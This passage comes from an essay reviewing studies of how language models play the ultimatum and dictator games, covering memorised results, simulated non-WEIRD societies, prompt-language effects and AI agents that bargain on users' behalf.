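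Recall of published results is a serious possibility because the ultimatum game is famous. Aher and colleagues admit that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. They wrote new versions of the other three experiments in their paper to guard against recall, but not of the ultimatum game. Fan and colleagues examined Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. Parts for game theory and for descriptions of research studies were among the most active during the game. The model seems to process the game as an experiment, which makes recall more likely but does not prove it, since a model could recognize the game, as an economics student would, without repeating published results.

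Bin Tareaf tested memory more directly by changing the payoffs. In one version, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A player who only wants points should now reject anything below 40, while a player who repeats what people did in the published experiments would keep the old threshold. Of twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only one set its threshold correctly, and it was also the only one specially trained in reasoning. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. One model started refusing low offers when the payoffs changed, but its threshold was typical of people.

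That last model's behavior looks like recall of the human results. The other models are harder to classify, and simple recall doesn't explain a threshold that moves the wrong way or doesn't exist. Results in the public goods game were also mixed. Eight of the eleven models made first contributions close to human ones, but none matched human contributions after ten rounds.

The study by Zhang and colleagues also counts against the idea that models only repeat a remembered number for each game. They compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it played the dictator game generously and selfishly, then used the difference to push the model toward either behavior. Pushing it toward generosity raised its gifts in the dictator game, and also its offers and the smallest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. The same push hardly affected its answers to number puzzles that didn't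 involve other people. So the model has something like a tendency toward fairness that carries over between games, though all of these games are well known and may have appeared together in its training data.

Such a tendency could come from either stage of training. WEIRD text describes so many ways to play that, as an explanation, it can fit almost any result. To be testable, the explanation has to predict a particular pattern, and the obvious candidate is the way students play. But GPT-4o splits the money evenly in the dictator game and accepts an offer of $1, which doesn't match how students play.

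They fit post-training better, since an agreeable assistant might well share equally and ask for little in return. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds. The greedy and selfless players nearly always chose strategies that suited their roles, but the results were less extreme than the researchers expected from greedy or selfless people. They suspect that training on human preferences moderates the models' behavior, but they did not compare any model before and after that training.

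Researchers could test whether WEIRD text or post-training better explains a model's bargaining by having it complete scenes like Aher's after pretraining alone and again after post-training. The offers should range from almost nothing to almost everything, to catch refusals at both ends. If the model played like a student both before and after post-training, that would be good evidence that its bargaining norms came from WEIRD text. If its play varied widely at first and settled on equal splits and easy acceptance only after post-training, then post-training would be the better explanation. Repeating both tests with altered payoffs would show how much of its play was memorized.

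Even clear evidence that post-training explains how the models bargain would not rule out a WEIRD influence, because the second step of the argument covers feedback as well as text. Atari and colleagues ask whose feedback companies use to adjust their models. If the raters were mostly Americans, they could have passed on their idea of how a polite assistant should behave, which may be quite different from how they would bargain over their own money.

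## Language models playing as other peoples and in other languages

The fourth step of the argument is that models keep bargaining by WEIRD norms even when they represent people from other societies or act for them. Researchers can test part of this by describing a society to a model, telling it to play as a member, and comparing its play with the games Henrich's teams recorded there. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja did this for six societies. Five of them, the Machiguenga, Hadza, Tsimané, Aché and Orma, took part in Henrich's first project. The researchers knew of no such games with the sixth, the Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest.

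### Simulated villagers

The researchers searched Google for what characterizes each people. A program collected the text of the top results, cut it into chunks and picked out the most relevant ones. A language model turned these into a cultural profile that covered such things as the society's economy, kinship and values. The researchers then put the profile into the system prompt of GPT-3.5 and told it to answer as a typical member of the tribe.

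The stake was $10, which the prompt described as worth a day's work. The simulated proposer answered yes or no to every possible offer, from nothing to the whole stake in steps of 10%, instead of choosing one. The simulated responder accepted or refused each offer. The researchers asked every question 100 times. They also asked GPT-3.5 the questions without a profile and used its answers as a benchmark for WEIRD people.

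Answers differed significantly between the simulated societies in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, and González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the simulated players qualitatively resemble the real ones. The resemblance holds in one respect, in that the Machiguenga refused low offers less often than the Hadza in both the real and the simulated games. The simulated Machiguenga refused 54% of offers between 10% and 30% of the stake, while the simulated Hadza refused 77%.

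The actual numbers are much further apart. The table compares them for four societies. It leaves out the Orma because the study's appendix seems to list the wrong result for them. The appendix gives 31% as their average ultimatum offer, but Henrich and colleagues reported that figure for the dictator game.

| Society | Average offer, real players | Offer that simulated players approved most often | Real refusals, offers of 20% or less | Simulated refusals of a 20% offer |
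|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 60% | 1 of 10 | 58 of 100 |
| Hadza | 27% to 40%, by camp | 60% | 9 of 21 | 86 of 100 |
| Tsimané | 37% | 60% and 70% (tied) | 0 of 5 | 63 of 100 |
| Aché | 48% | 60% | 0 of 2 | 71 of 100 |

The real Machiguenga made the lowest offers of these four peoples, but the simulated Machiguenga accepted a 60% offer in 75 of 100 runs, more often than any other simulated group. The real Aché and Tsimané refused no offers, but their simulated counterparts refused most low ones, and the simulated Tsimané even rejected offers of the entire stake in 44 of 100 runs.

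The significance tests show only that changing the profile changes the answers, which could happen even if every profile moved them in the wrong direction. The 100 answers for a profile also come from repeated runs of one model, not from 100 villagers, so their spread is weak evidence of how much real people differ.

The dictator results are even harder to interpret. No simulated group agreed to any division more than 21 times in 100, although a real dictator has to choose some amount. The simulated Aché rejected giving nothing in 97 of 100 runs and rejected giving half in all 100. The prompt's wording may be the cause, since it said that an experimenter proposed giving "at most" a certain sum and asked whether the player accepted.

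This also undermines the study's main finding about the Yanomami. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the simulated Yanomami as the closest to pure self-interest, as dictators and as proposers, because they agreed to so few divisions. But a selfish dictator would agree to give nothing, and the simulated Yanomami agreed to that only once in 100 runs. They seem to have rejected nearly every division. There are no human results to compare, so nobody can check whether real Yanomami would play anything like this.

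### Where the refusals come from

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated players reject more offers than real people did. They suggest that the profiles may reflect how these societies have changed, since the web pages are recent and people in larger, more market-integrated communities may play more like WEIRD people. This is possible, but it makes the method very hard to test, because researchers can count a match with the old field data as a success and attribute a mismatch to social change.

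In the benchmark, GPT-3.5 refused almost every offer of half the stake or less when it was given no profile. A simpler explanation for the simulated villagers' many refusals may be that the model already tended to refuse, and the profile only partly offset this tendency.

That would support part of the fourth step, because the model's own habits would be affecting how it plays the role. But those habits are not WEIRD ones, so a model can fail to represent the Machiguenga without playing like an American. When GPT-3.5 played the dictator without a profile, it never agreed to give nothing, the most common choice among students. Students also don't refuse equal splits.

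González Bonorino and colleagues point out that most of the text behind the profiles, from sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, comes from WEIRD authors. Such pages tend to describe a people's ideals. One simulated Hadza player rejected an offer of 60% of the stake because getting more than the proposer went against Hadza egalitarianism. Real Hadza share far more grudgingly than this ideal suggests.

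The retrieved pages or GPT-3.5's training text may also describe the experiments that the simulation is supposed to predict. A revised version from late 2025, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, calls its results a proof of concept and says they do not meet the standard for ruling out such leaks. Leaked results could explain the simulation's matches with the field data but can't explain the mismatches, since a model that repeated Henrich's results would have had the Machiguenga offering about a quarter of the stake.

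GPT-3.5 is also very old by late-2026 standards. González Bonorino and colleagues tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players and saw no significant gains, but those models are old too. A current model might use the same profile much better.

More detailed information about the players can bring models' play closer to that of real people. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated players 21 measured traits of a real person in the United States, including altruism, patience and willingness to punish. Without these traits, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100. Adding the traits made the models refuse unfair offers more often and shrank the gap between GPT-4o's responses and those of real players by about two thirds. The gap for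 its offers shrank by less than a fifth.

A prompt can move a model's refusals closer to those of a real population. But the traits in these prompts came from paid experiments, and some are almost exactly what the ultimatum game measures. An encyclopedia article about the Tsimané contains nothing comparable. The study also covered only Americans, so it can't show whether the method works for people whose norms differ more from the model's defaults.

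### Bargaining in another language

A model may behave differently when people use it in their own language, even if they don't describe their culture. *The Language of Bargaining* reports 4,320 games between pairs of models, a third of them ultimatum games. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each played only against the other three. In most games, the prompt told them to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi and to "negotiate accordingly". The English games had no instruction about language.

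The researchers then repeated the ultimatum games with three other prompts. Two reworded the instruction and one put it in the target language.

| Language | Accepted, original prompt | Accepted, other prompts | First offer, original prompt | First offer, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 91.9% to 93.3% | 43.3% | 41.4% to 43.0% |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 83.7% to 89.2% | 45.1% | 42.7% to 46.4% |
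| Gujarati | 84.4% | 73.3% to 78.3% | 43.2% | 41.6% to 44.6% |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 68.9% to 75.8% | 38.0% | 37.4% to 41.1% |

Models accepted significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English with all four prompts, so the effect is probably not a fluke. But its size depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In the original test, acceptance was about 6 points lower in Punjabi than in English, and changing the prompt lowered Punjabi acceptance by a further 11 to 18 points. The evidence for low first offers in Punjabi is weaker, since they differed significantly from the English ones with only one of the three other prompts.

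The comparison with English is also not quite fair, because the English players got no language instruction. The other games differed both in language and in having an extra line that told the model how to behave. The words "negotiate accordingly" in that line could easily prompt a model to act out a stereotype of how Punjabi speakers haggle.

Even a clean language effect would not show that the model had picked up a cultural norm. For that, researchers would need Gujarati and Punjabi speakers to play the same game, and the study had no human players. The paper states that its results are not evidence about how real people negotiate. When the models bargained over a price instead, they reached agreement slightly more often in all three Indian languages than in English. A general norm of refusing poor deals should have led to more refusals in both games.

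Translations can also differ in more than language. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation varied between the five languages they used, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the outcomes as penalties and then told the player to maximize a reward. Han and colleagues therefore warn against reading the differences as linguistic or cultural. The language that produced the most cooperation also varied from model to model, which would be odd if prompting in a language made models follow its speakers' norms.

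In the same study, each player's prompt included a line telling it that it was cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told they were selfish, at every size of payoff. A description of a whole culture could also have the opposite of its intended effect, which is a reason to be careful with cultural profiles.

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) used a newer model and a more realistic task. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled as buyer and seller over 12 items from a set of American online listings. They reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. Buyers' opening offers hardly differed between the languages. The gap arose later in the negotiations because sellers conceded more in Korean, so recording only first offers would not have revealed it.

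Almost all of this gap came from buyers with a neutral or stubborn persona. Cooperative buyers reached a deal 98.6% of the time in both languages. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the test with Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap was about half as large and might have been due to chance. They also translated the persona instructions, and "headstrong" may simply sound weaker in Korean. The Korean negotiations kept the American locations and dollar prices, so they don't show how Koreans haggle. Still, as Eom and Khandwekar point out, users could get different deals depending on the language of their interface, which matters to those users whether or not culture is the cause.

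### Agents that bargain for people

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiments that test whether agents negotiating for users from different countries get the results those users wanted. The closest evidence is about how people want to use such agents and what they think the agents should do.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with help from a language model. 44% preferred a model that only gave advice, and 19% preferred one that acted for them. Yet groups gained significantly only when they could let the model act for them, because people who got advice often changed or ignored it. A user who reviews each offer could catch one that breaks a local norm, but in this study such review lowered the group's earnings.

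Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what a model should do with someone else's money. They showed 1,153 people in the United Kingdom every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Another 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

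The British participants thought an equal split was the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a model made it. They judged low offers more harshly when a model made them. The Americans considered it just as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. They also thought it more appropriate to reject a hyper-fair offer if a model had made it, perhaps because the model was giving away too much of its user's money.

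These norms fit the equal splits that many models make by default, but not some models' tendency to give away more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou studied only two rich Western countries and say that norms in other countries may differ.

Suppose an agent has 100 to divide on behalf of its user and offers 60, which is generous by Los Angeles standards. The responder comes from a community like the Gnau, where accepting a large gift creates a debt. For illustration, say that responders there refuse an offer of 60 half the time and an equal split one time in five. Offering 60 then earns the user 20 on average, while an equal split would have earned 40. The responder also loses, getting 30 on average instead of 40.

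If the agent assumes that people refuse only offers that are too low, it could make things worse in a real negotiation by responding to the refusal with an offer of 70. The exchange would not necessarily correct this assumption. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that current technical standards for communication between agents cover how messages are transmitted, not whether the resulting deal is good.

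A cultural profile might prevent the mistake, but only if it mentioned that accepting a gift creates a debt and the model applied that rule to money offered by a stranger's software. Nobody has asked the Gnau whether they would see such an offer as a gift, and they might not.

An agent acting for the responder could make the opposite mistake. It might treat 60 out of 100 as an excellent deal and accept at once, leaving its user with a debt they would have refused.
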